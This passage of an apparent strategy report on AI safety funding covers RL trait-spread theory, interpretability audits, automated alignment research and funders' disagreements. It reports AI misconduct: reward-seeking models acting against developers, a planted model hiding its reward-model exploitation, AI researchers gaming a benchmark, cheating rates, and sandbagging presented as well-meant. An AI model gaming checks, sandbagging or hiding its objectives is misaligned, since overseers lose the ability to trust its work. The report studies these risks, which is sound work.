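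In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that the quality of the typical MATS fellow had fallen continuously, and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. The author disagreed, noting that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability had consistently improved. The critic answered that mentors might be giving higher ratings because more of them now wanted only machine learning skills.

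Both could be right, since a programme can select better engineers who know less about strategy. The author attributed the critic's impression to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research. Another commenter described the same shift as MATS replacing people who worked on the real problems with people who worked on easy but useless ones. They disagree about whether the shift was good, and empirical work may well deserve the extra people. But if a programme's growth can move so many people towards one kind of research, a funder cannot assume that its graduates will spread across different kinds. The author says MATS does consider research diversity when selecting mentors.

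A funder can influence this by paying for mentors in neglected areas or reserving places for them. Adoption is an obvious candidate, because in the earlier example with substitutes it was worth far more than another means of detection. MATS found that many technically strong applicants for governance jobs did not know how government works, such as which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people could learn much of this only on the job, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Such a fellowship would target one subproblem, though a funder would probably list it under field-building.

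## Basic science and AI-assisted research

New researchers achieve more when they have reliable knowledge to build on. Basic science could provide that knowledge by explaining how training shapes a model's goals, how a model represents concepts, and how a trait learned in one setting spreads to others. AI-assisted research could speed up this basic science, as well as direct work on each subproblem.

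A funder can tell basic science from a targeted fix by asking how many subproblems would use the result. Anthropic's advice chats nearly eliminated blackmail in its tests, which fixed one kind of failure. A theory of why those chats worked so much better than realistic examples would have wider uses. It could help developers specify what they want, choose training that needs to hold up in new situations, and judge which hidden motives a training run might produce, though it would do little to make companies adopt any of the resulting methods.

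Suppose a scientific result would help with four of the five subproblems in the earlier two-world example, in both worlds. Adding about 2.4 percentage points to each of the four would raise overall success as much as a targeted project that adds 10 points to one. But basic research often produces nothing useful. If the chance of a usable result is one in three, a success would have to add nearly 7 points to each of the four to match the targeted project on average.

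The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued for studying training dynamics in particular. Developers control only a few settings, such as the learning rate and the mix of data, yet these settings determine what the network becomes. Researchers have observed sudden jumps in capability and critical periods during training, but they have no concise theory that predicts them. AISI wants to know which few quantities would describe a training run well enough to predict its outcome, and what would change that outcome.

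### How reinforcement learning spreads traits

Teun van der Weij and colleagues attempted part of such a theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They wanted to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning (RL) and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures. Debate on the question has mostly been qualitative, and measurements would let people with different intuitions test them.

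In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any trait that tends to accompany high scores can therefore spread, even if the grader doesn't score it. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers sound very confident. The confident answers are right 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and the grader rewards only correctness. If the next version of the model gives each kind of answer in proportion to the total reward it earned, about 48 percent of its answers will sound confident.

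Population geneticists have an equation for this, named after George Price. In its simplest form, which assumes that the trait itself doesn't alter as it is passed on, it is:

change in frequency = Cov(trait, reward) ÷ average reward

In the example, a covariance of 0.048 and an average reward of 0.58 give a rise of 8 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the equation with a toy model whose reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer, and both changes closely matched the equation. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

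Developers have already used similar mathematics on a real model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers could predict how a behaviour would change during RL from two facts about the model before RL began: how often it showed the behaviour (π), and how much extra reward it earned by doing so (g). Their equation is:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, and κη is a constant for a given training recipe. The behaviour changes slowly when it is rare, because training seldom gets a chance to reinforce it, and when nearly every answer shows it, because few answers without it remain for comparison. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent. Removing most examples of a bad habit before RL would greatly delay the habit but not prevent it.

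The team fitted the constant on one run, then tested a related equation for reward on 318 runs, where predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. The team also used such predictions to design filters and changes to the reward, which suppressed habits such as rigid templates and needless formatting. Those habits are trivial compared with deception and very easy to count. The same approach would work on deception only if someone could measure how often it occurs.

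### Varied training and reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of training task, each with its own grader). One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and acts on that, whatever the task.

An example with invented numbers shows why the variety of training environments might matter. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment takes 50 attempts there to learn, while learning to work out what any grader rewards takes 400 attempts across any mix of environments. With 5 environments, the model learns all the local tricks after about 250 attempts, before it has learned the general strategy. With 50 environments, each one gets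 only 20 attempts, so the model learns the general strategy but none of the local tricks.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows the same tendency under explicit assumptions. It classes each attempt as reward-seeking or not, and tracks how well each approach scores, how quickly each improves with practice, and how much practice in one environment helps in another. When reward-seeking starts with an advantage, it can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided there are enough environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments are needed, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

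This depends on reward-seeking transferring between environments at least as well as local skills do. The toy model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not improve reward-seeking on it, which its creator considers probably quite unrealistic. One commenter wanted the model to include the difficulty of learning, since a reward-seeker that still needs every local skill gains nothing from the extra reasoning. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with graders. Varied training might simply produce more general abilities of that kind.

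The available experiments test a related claim, that RL makes models more inclined to seek reward. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a single RL run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and some other authority, such as its users, preferred another, then observed whose preference it followed. Apollo Research concluded that RL can increase reward-seeking over the course of training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions if they believe this will earn more reward.

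A participant in an ARENA course then tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Both results could be right if something in o3's training encouraged reward-seeking and Olmo's training lacked it. The cause might be the variety of training environments, but it might also be the length of training or the size of the model. To test whether variety matters, an experiment would have to change the number of environments and hold the rest fixed.

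If the prediction holds, it matters for four of the five subproblems:

- **Specification:** developers would need to check which traits accompany high scores, as well as what the grader rewards.
- **Generalisation:** a reward-seeker may behave well only where it expects someone to grade it.
- **Oversight:** a model that studies its graders will find their mistakes.
- **Detection:** investigators would know which training runs deserve the closest look.

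If the prediction is right, companies are less likely to narrow training for safety, because varied training is also a way to make models more broadly capable. Narrowing it would probably carry a high safety tax, in the form of less capable models.

Reward-seeking need not involve a grand plan. Much of this work draws on a behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, which uses "motivation" to describe a pattern that helps people predict what a model will do. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts. In unfamiliar situations, a reward-seeker could be harmless if it tried to do what a good grader would approve of, or very dangerous if it concluded that nobody was grading.

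The spread of traits can also help developers, as it did when OpenAI trained models on beneficial traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that those gains persisted even under adversarial pressure. A science of RL would be most valuable if it let developers predict whether the spread will help or harm.

Outside evaluators already have a use for some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the claims they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Someone who can measure the pressures in a training run has a much better chance of testing that claim than someone who sees only the finished model.

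### What interpretability found and where people use it

Interpretability researchers study the internal activity of trained models. One of their clearest tests was an auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. The company trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF and hide that it was doing so, and four human teams tried to discover this objective. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's internals and training data, which the fourth team lacked. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

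Searching the training data also helped, so the game does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough. The researchers had also planted the objective themselves and knew there was something to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that people outside Anthropic could compare auditing methods on the same problem.

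Other tools give developers some control over a model without fully explaining it. In a summary of an interview about Owain Evans's research, Qureshi describes persona vectors, a form of representation engineering that lets researchers monitor and adjust traits such as flattery or malice without knowing everything the model associates with them. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's hidden activity in ordinary words. In principle, they could reveal a plan to deceive even when that model's behaviour looked harmless.

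These tools can help with several subproblems, particularly detection, oversight and generalisation, and they are starting to be used in ordinary AI development. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is another of OpenAI's embedded assessors. thezvi reports that its main objective is to monitor and debug training runs.

The goals of interpretability research have changed. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and said it would give work on them lower priority. That December, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and judge its progress on tasks with measurable results.

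This is a serious objection to funding understanding for its own sake, because it comes from people who had tried that approach. Acting on it brings interpretability closer to targeted research, with the same quick feedback and the same risk that success on the chosen task will not carry over. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in the same month. There is a case for continuing some of that work, because a real understanding of a network might reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, while a tool for finding harmful intent helps only someone who already knows to look for it.

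### Slow results and faster capabilities

Delay reduces the value of basic science more than that of a targeted fix. In the earlier model of five subproblems and five remaining years, the chance of solving them all is 10.1 percent. A discovery that made all safety research 20 percent faster would raise this chance to 16.7 percent if it came immediately, but only to 12.6 percent if it took three years. Doubling the speed of research on one subproblem from the start would raise it to 13.8 percent, more than the late discovery would.

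The discovery may also fail to apply to the systems that matter. Biologists who study fruit flies can check their conclusions in other animals, but alignment researchers cannot check theirs on future models and do not yet know what those models will look like, as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out. The post calls for a science of model organisms that would predict which test models are worth studying. That science would itself be a shared investment, since most targeted projects rely on test models.

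Another objection is that knowledge about training helps anyone who trains AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recently published evidence of how much RL adds to capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses, which measure how well the underlying model predicts text, were almost the same at 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warned that flawed reward environments can lead agents to pursue high scores. A better theory of RL could therefore help companies both avoid a dangerous trait and build a stronger model. Beam's developers used closely related equations to forecast both unwanted habits and gains in reward.

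Even a discovery that helps safety research a great deal can leave it further behind if it speeds up AI development more. Suppose dangerous systems are five years away, and alignment needs six more years of work that has to happen in sequence. A result that saves safety researchers six months and AI companies nine would increase the shortfall from 12 months to 15. Soares's essay *a note about differential technological development* gives a reason to think that much alignment work has to happen in sequence. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without a researcher withdrawing for several years to rebuild the basic concepts, and expects alignment to need similar effort.

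The risk that a safety project will speed up AI developers depends partly on what it would reveal. Knowing which environments encourage reward-seeking mostly helps developers avoid those environments, while an equation that forecasts reward gains is useful for any model they want to sell. The risk also depends on whether companies would soon have found the same thing themselves. Many more people work on RL at these companies than in safety research, so an outside team may speed them up very little.

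### Measured results from AI researchers

AI-assisted research could solve the problem of slow results by doing the work faster. Two experiments at Anthropic give some idea of its progress so far.

The first used the auditing game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an AI investigator interpretability tools and let it talk to the model with the hidden objective. Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator found the objective 13 percent of the time. When a second system combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. Three of the four human teams had succeeded, but each team had several people and days to work, whereas a company can run an AI investigator on every new model.

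The second experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerned weak-to-strong generalisation. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

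The best method the AI researchers found scored 0.94 on new maths problems and 0.47 on coding. But the method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. Some of the AI researchers also looked for shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer.

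The task suited AI because a computer could score each idea within hours, and most of the early gains may come from tasks like this. AI systems also help in less formal ways. *Physics of RL*, for instance, used simulations written by GPT-5.3-Codex, which saves a modest amount of work for someone who already knows what to simulate.

If AI speeds up only the easily scored subproblems, the benefit to overall success is limited. In the model with five years left, if AI makes research ten times faster on only three of the five subproblems, the chance of solving all five rises from 10 to 40 percent. Doubling the speed on all five would raise it to 48 percent.

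### When nobody can check the answer in time

People still have to decide whether to believe the results AI systems report. Suppose a human team spends 60 percent of a project producing results and 40 percent checking them. If AI makes production ten times faster and checking takes as long as before, the project goes only 2.2 times faster. Infinitely fast production would raise this to 2.5.

Some claims are quick to check, such as whether a new deception test finds planted flaws. A company can't run a comparable check on the claim that a system far more capable than its overseers will remain honest once it could stop being honest without risk to itself. If that claim were false, the result would be one of the hidden failures Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox.

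Some scientific predictions have taken centuries to check. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before that, using judgement that Patel doubts anyone could turn into a reward for training AI.

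Judgement also fails to reliably separate true conclusions from false ones. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unknown planet, and found Neptune almost exactly where they expected it. Mercury's orbit was irregular too, so they predicted another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. The reasoning was equally good in both cases, and astronomers could only tell which prediction was right by observation. An AI researcher might offer an equally good argument that a superintelligence is safe, but developers would have to act on the argument before anyone could test its conclusion.

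Models that seek high scores make checking harder, since they have learned to produce work that satisfies the checker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples that include writing the expected answers into code, training on the test data and playing down problems. The newest models do this less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent.

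At those rates, a research system given 1,000 opportunities to cheat would do so about 8 or 41 times. People can find many such cases when they have a correct answer to compare with. They would find fewer in a literature review or an argument about superintelligence, where weak work and good work can look very similar.

### Carlsmith's case for automation and Soares's objection

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines whether developers can get past this limit. The aim is an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best humans and that people can safely trust to do it. Carlsmith thinks building such a system is extremely important because human researchers may have too little time to do the work themselves. He thinks there is a real chance of success, but also many ways to fail.

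Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research. Experiments on training or interpretability resemble other science, so people should be able to evaluate them about as well. Conceptual research, such as reasoning about how a new kind of system might go wrong, is harder to judge, and experts often disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith therefore sees value in automating empirical research first. This could produce better oversight and better ways to read a model's internal activity, which people could then use to supervise conceptual research.

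Evaluation could fail even if the AI systems had no bad intentions, because nobody could tell good work from bad. A scheming system might also sabotage the work or deliberately withhold effort. Developers might avoid that by training systems that don't scheme, or by getting useful work out of a suspect system under close monitoring. Carlsmith warns that even then they could run out of time or devote too little computing power to the work.

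Carlsmith's order of work depends on empirical progress coming soon enough, and on empirical methods still working when the questions become conceptual. The experiments so far mainly address the easier, empirical questions. They also leave out much of what has to go well beyond the technical work. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) concentrates on the technical side of the problem but describes other aspects as crucially important too. For example, an AI system can draft a regulation or a safety standard, but a government or a company still has to accept it.

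Soares expects the conceptual half to fail. In the comment on Plan A that thezvi quotes, Soares predicted that people and AI systems working together would settle on wrong answers, and that people would ignore an honest warning to back off.

The first part of this objection fits Soares's observation in *a note about differential technological development* (2022) that technical fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a later generation, trained on that work, can replace them. AI systems learn from the existing literature, and people who share its assumptions grade the systems' work. The systems could therefore extend a mistaken approach very quickly, and agreement among thousands of copies would look like confirmation.

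Experiments have helped scientists escape bad concepts, and AI could run far more experiments. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, which would compress four years of solitary thought into about two weeks. That would address the shortage of sequential time, though Kokotajlo makes this conditional on the systems actually being aligned. It would address Soares's worry about wrong answers only where researchers can test their answers against reality.

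The prediction that people would ignore bad news is harder to assess. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, but only for a few weeks and after incidents that anyone could see. If a research team concluded that current methods could never produce a safe superintelligence, it would be asking companies to give up far more, based on an argument rather than a visible incident.

### One assistant working on every subproblem

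If most safety teams use the same AI system, a flaw in it can affect all of their work. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks as a case of GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. The essay argues that the motives behind recent incidents of this kind often look well-meant. GLM-5.3's apparent motive, for example, was concern that dishonest shortcuts would contaminate future training data. Even well-meant sandbagging would be a problem for a safety team, because the team would unknowingly draw conclusions from work that the assistant had deliberately not done properly.

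Redwood Research also considers how bad motivations in one copy of an AI system might spread to others. They could spread through files, messages and training data that the copies share, so researchers working on separate subproblems could end up with assistants corrupted in the same way, even if the researchers never chose to share anything.

Although a shared assistant has drawbacks, it can raise the chance that every subproblem escapes hidden flaws in the research. Suppose each of five necessary subproblems has a 10 percent chance of being ruined by such a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five escape is 59 percent. If all five instead rely on one assistant, with a 10 percent chance of a flaw that ruins them all, the chance is 90 percent. As before, correlation helps because the failures happen together.

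Using one AI assistant to build several protections is dangerous when they are meant to back each other up. If oversight and detection each have a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent when the flaws are independent, but 10 percent when one assistant built both and the flaws always occur together. A misaligned assistant may also raise the 10 percent figure, because it would be building the tests meant to detect misaligned systems.

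Developers could have a different AI model check the work. If each protection failed 10 percent of the time and half of those failures were shared, the chance of both failing would be about 5 percent under the beta-factor model, compared with 1 percent if the failures were independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so the shared portion of failures may well be large. People who can do some of the research without AI are therefore worth more than their output suggests, because they are the main source of independent checks.

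### Whether safety gains more than capabilities

AI systems that speed up safety research also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more dangerous. The table assumes that AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, so five remaining years become two and a half. Without AI assistance, the chance of solving all five subproblems would be 10.1 percent.

| Speed-up in safety research | Chance of solving all five |
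|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.1% |
| 2 times | 10.1% |
| 3 times | 28.3% |

Capabilities research starts with two advantages over safety research. Its results can usually be scored, so AI systems can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, and companies already fund it on a much larger scale. In this model, if human checking limits safety research to a 1.5-fold speed-up, AI assistance leaves the world worse off, even though every safety team gets more done.

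A funder can't prevent that by declining to use AI, because companies will automate capabilities research anyway. Refusing would leave safety research at its original speed with half the time, and the chance of success would fall to 0.9 percent. The funder can, however, influence how much AI speeds up safety research. A general tool for automating experiments would help both kinds of research, and companies would probably have built it without the funder's help. Money is better spent where alignment research lags: on computing power reserved for it, test models with planted flaws that let AI systems score their own ideas, and experts who can judge the conceptual work that no test can score.

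## Where strategists disagree, and why

The value of the next grant depends on what others already fund. Published data show that spending on AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people working on it. The data include little on how that spending is split between technical research, governance and field-building, the split strategists argue about most.

### Money and people in 2026

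Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put the expected total for this year at more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders as of 1 November.

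| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
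| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders also give to each other. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, the sum of two funds' public grant lists, is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, because by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and young people. The table leaves out most government research and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

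Nobody publishes a reliable total for governance funding. A 2026 essay, *stop donating to AI safety research*, found the word "policy" in three entries on a list of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A commenter named five more policy grants, each above $1 million. Even so, the largest grants this year lean towards research and training. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, raised $50 million from the same funder for two years.

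Counting people gives a more balanced picture. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It has no separate figure for field-builders. The author estimated each organisation's staff intuitively after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count could be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

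Technical staff were growing by about 21 percent a year and other staff by about 30 percent. If those rates continued, the field had nearly 1,400 people by September 2026, and funding per person rose from about $0.5 million to $1.3 million in a year. The dollar amounts themselves mean little, because companies pay some of these people and many grants cover several years. But such a steep increase suggests that money is no longer the scarcest resource for the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it wants its strongest grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries.

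Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, and the Associated Press reported a value of about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. At that price, the pledges would be worth roughly $170 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted the founders' stakes. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety each year, it would nearly match the total in the table.

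The pledges are not binding, and a lot of the money may go to malaria prevention or animal welfare. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes charities for both obscure and familiar causes preparing for the money. Within AI safety, Transformer expects more of it to go to groups that do evaluations and alignment research than to groups that want to stop the industry. Some groups will refuse it. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies or their executives because it has to judge the companies' work.

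### What leaders wanted more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to name up to three of 14 sub-fields that most deserved significantly more resources. Of the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest, and US-China relations was also in the leading group.

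That is weak support for technical research, though the format makes it look slightly weaker than it is. If everyone had picked three options at random, each option would have received 21 percent.

The attendees also rated how much effort each type of risk should get, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most wanted extra work on the risk of people using AI to seize lasting power, with 43 of the 59 favouring an increase. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, but people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and the median forecast was 2033. Anyone who has since moved their forecast forward, as the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work has, may also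 have changed their mind about misalignment.

In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint. They disagreed about how well alignment was going and about AI-assisted research, which some treated as a strategy and others as little more than a hope.

The published results drew three main criticisms:

- **Selection.** One attendee thought the guest list represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another critic missed the sharpest opponents of the consensus, and objected to averaging a few influential thinkers with many less influential guests.
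- **Memos.** Organisers had put memos about AI-enabled human takeover on the reading list, and respondents then rated it highly. An organiser answered that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably replied before reading any.
- **An ambiguous question.** Some people may have said "more" to everything because they wanted the whole field to grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case more for one risk has to mean less for another. A score of −0.14 could come from either group and would mean something different in each.

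An older survey, reported by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (May 2024), asked about 125 alignment researchers instead of leaders. Most did not think their field was on track to solve alignment, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, less excited about getting AI to solve the problem, and least excited about theory. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Nearly all of the respondents came through posts on LessWrong, so this sample has its own bias. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (May 2024) had a similar mixture of hopes: technical solutions, a culture of safety among researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI.

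The two surveys are compatible. Researchers in 2024 said which technical approaches looked promising, while leaders in 2026 said what the world was short of. The researchers' support for a slowdown also suggests that many already doubted technical work would be enough.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Strategists disagree partly about whether success needs a plan. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) that people need a plan when they will certainly fail without one and must achieve several difficult things to succeed. He did not think AI risk met these conditions. He saw a reasonable chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He therefore proposed four kinds of work, each of which could help even if people neglected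 the other three.

| Work | A small success | A large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate training feedback happens to be enough for the first human-level systems | A cheap method works on systems far beyond human ability |
| Standards and monitoring | Several companies adopt a flawed voluntary standard, and others lose staff or customers by refusing | Governments make it law and enforce it abroad |
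| A careful, successful AI company | It pays for safety work and develops practices that rivals copy | It uses a lead of several months for automated alignment research |
| Information security | Even a government would struggle to steal a powerful model | Probably little more, unless someone builds a place that can contain misaligned systems |

In this report's terms, Karnofsky sees the structure as largely redundant, while Soares sees it as all-needed. The four approaches also reinforce each other. For example, a convincing technical demonstration of a deceptive model would strengthen the case for standards, and better security protects the lead that a careful company needs.

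Karnofsky acknowledged that standards might slow down cautious companies and let reckless ones overtake them. He called helping an AI company the riskiest of the four, because such companies can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders cannot reliably tell which leaders to trust. He also disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic and led the work on the version of its safety policy released in February 2026. Transformer reports that by then he was arguing for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics see that as motivated reasoning. His argument could still be right, but a funder might want to hear it from someone with less at stake.

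Karnofsky thought personal fit was a reasonable guide for most people choosing among the four. If one kind of work is twice as valuable on average but someone would be five times as productive at another, that person should usually do the second. So a good engineer and a good lobbyist can share every belief about AI and still take different jobs.

### Why the level of risk settles less than it seems to

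Strategists who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree on how to divide a budget. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a long slowdown by *p*, and the slowdown would remove a share *s* of the risk. On average, the campaign removes *p* × *s* of the risk. Suppose a research project would remove a share *f*, and there is a chance *c* that nobody else would have done the work in time. On average, the project removes *f* × *c* of the risk. Neither product depends on the size of the risk, so putting it at 90 percent rather than 9 percent does not by itself change which one to fund.

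Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, give estimates of takeover risk that differ by a factor of two, but they expect Plan A to remove fairly similar shares of that risk. Greenblatt thinks Plan A would cut the risk from 45 to 19 percent, a 58 percent reduction. Kokotajlo expects it to cut the risk from 90 percent to at most 30 percent, a reduction of at least 67 percent.

Changing the other quantities can reverse the choice. For example, a campaign with a 0.5 percent chance of bringing about a slowdown that would remove 60 percent of the risk removes 0.3 percent of the risk on average. A research project that would remove 1 percent of the risk, with a 50 percent chance that nobody else would do the work, removes 0.5 percent on average, so it is the better choice. If alignment is harder and the project would remove only 0.4 percent, its average effect falls to 0.2 percent and the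 campaign is better. The project's average effect also falls to 0.2 percent if alignment is no harder but companies have an 80 percent chance of doing the work themselves.

A pessimist who thinks technical research will fail and an optimist who thinks companies have the problem under control can both decline to fund more research. Both views may have contributed to the summit's low vote for technical research.

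The table places seven people by the assumptions behind their choices. Shah's views date from 2022 and Karnofsky's from 2023.

| Person | Outlook for alignment | Outlook for governance | Favoured work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Very poor, even with AI assistants | Poor record in the pandemic | An indefinite shutdown |
| Michael Dickens | Researchers will probably not succeed in time | A pause will probably fail too | Advocacy for a global ban |
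| Daniel Kokotajlo | Possible in a few years with trustworthy AI help | A deal is unlikely but worth seeking | A verified slowdown |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Depends heavily on how hard people try | Even a partial deal would help | Safety work suited to each level of political will |
| Rohin Shah | Finds most people's case for alarm flawed | Mass outreach would often backfire | Careful work by company safety teams |
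| Holden Karnofsky | Could be easy or extremely hard | Weak standards still change behaviour | Four kinds of work, chosen by personal fit |
| Jan Leike | Good for current models, unsolved for superhuman ones | Not part of the argument | Automating alignment research |

### How hard alignment is, and how many attempts remain

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is the fullest statement of optimism from someone doing alignment research at a company. In early 2025, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. By January 2026 he thought the memo had not held up. Anthropic's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misconduct and another judges the result. The scores of Anthropic's models improved greatly over six months, and OpenAI's and Google's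 models improved too.

Leike concluded that test awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement, which suggests the models had not just learned to recognise tests. Anthropic had removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and better behaved.

Others have become more optimistic too. According to Transformer, in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evan Hubinger is more guarded in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he also considers most current models pretty well aligned.

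This would probably not reassure Soares, because the dispute is about models that do not exist yet. Leike agrees that superhuman systems are the hard part. He reports that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress and did not really know why. He and Soares disagree about how strongly success with today's models predicts success with later ones.

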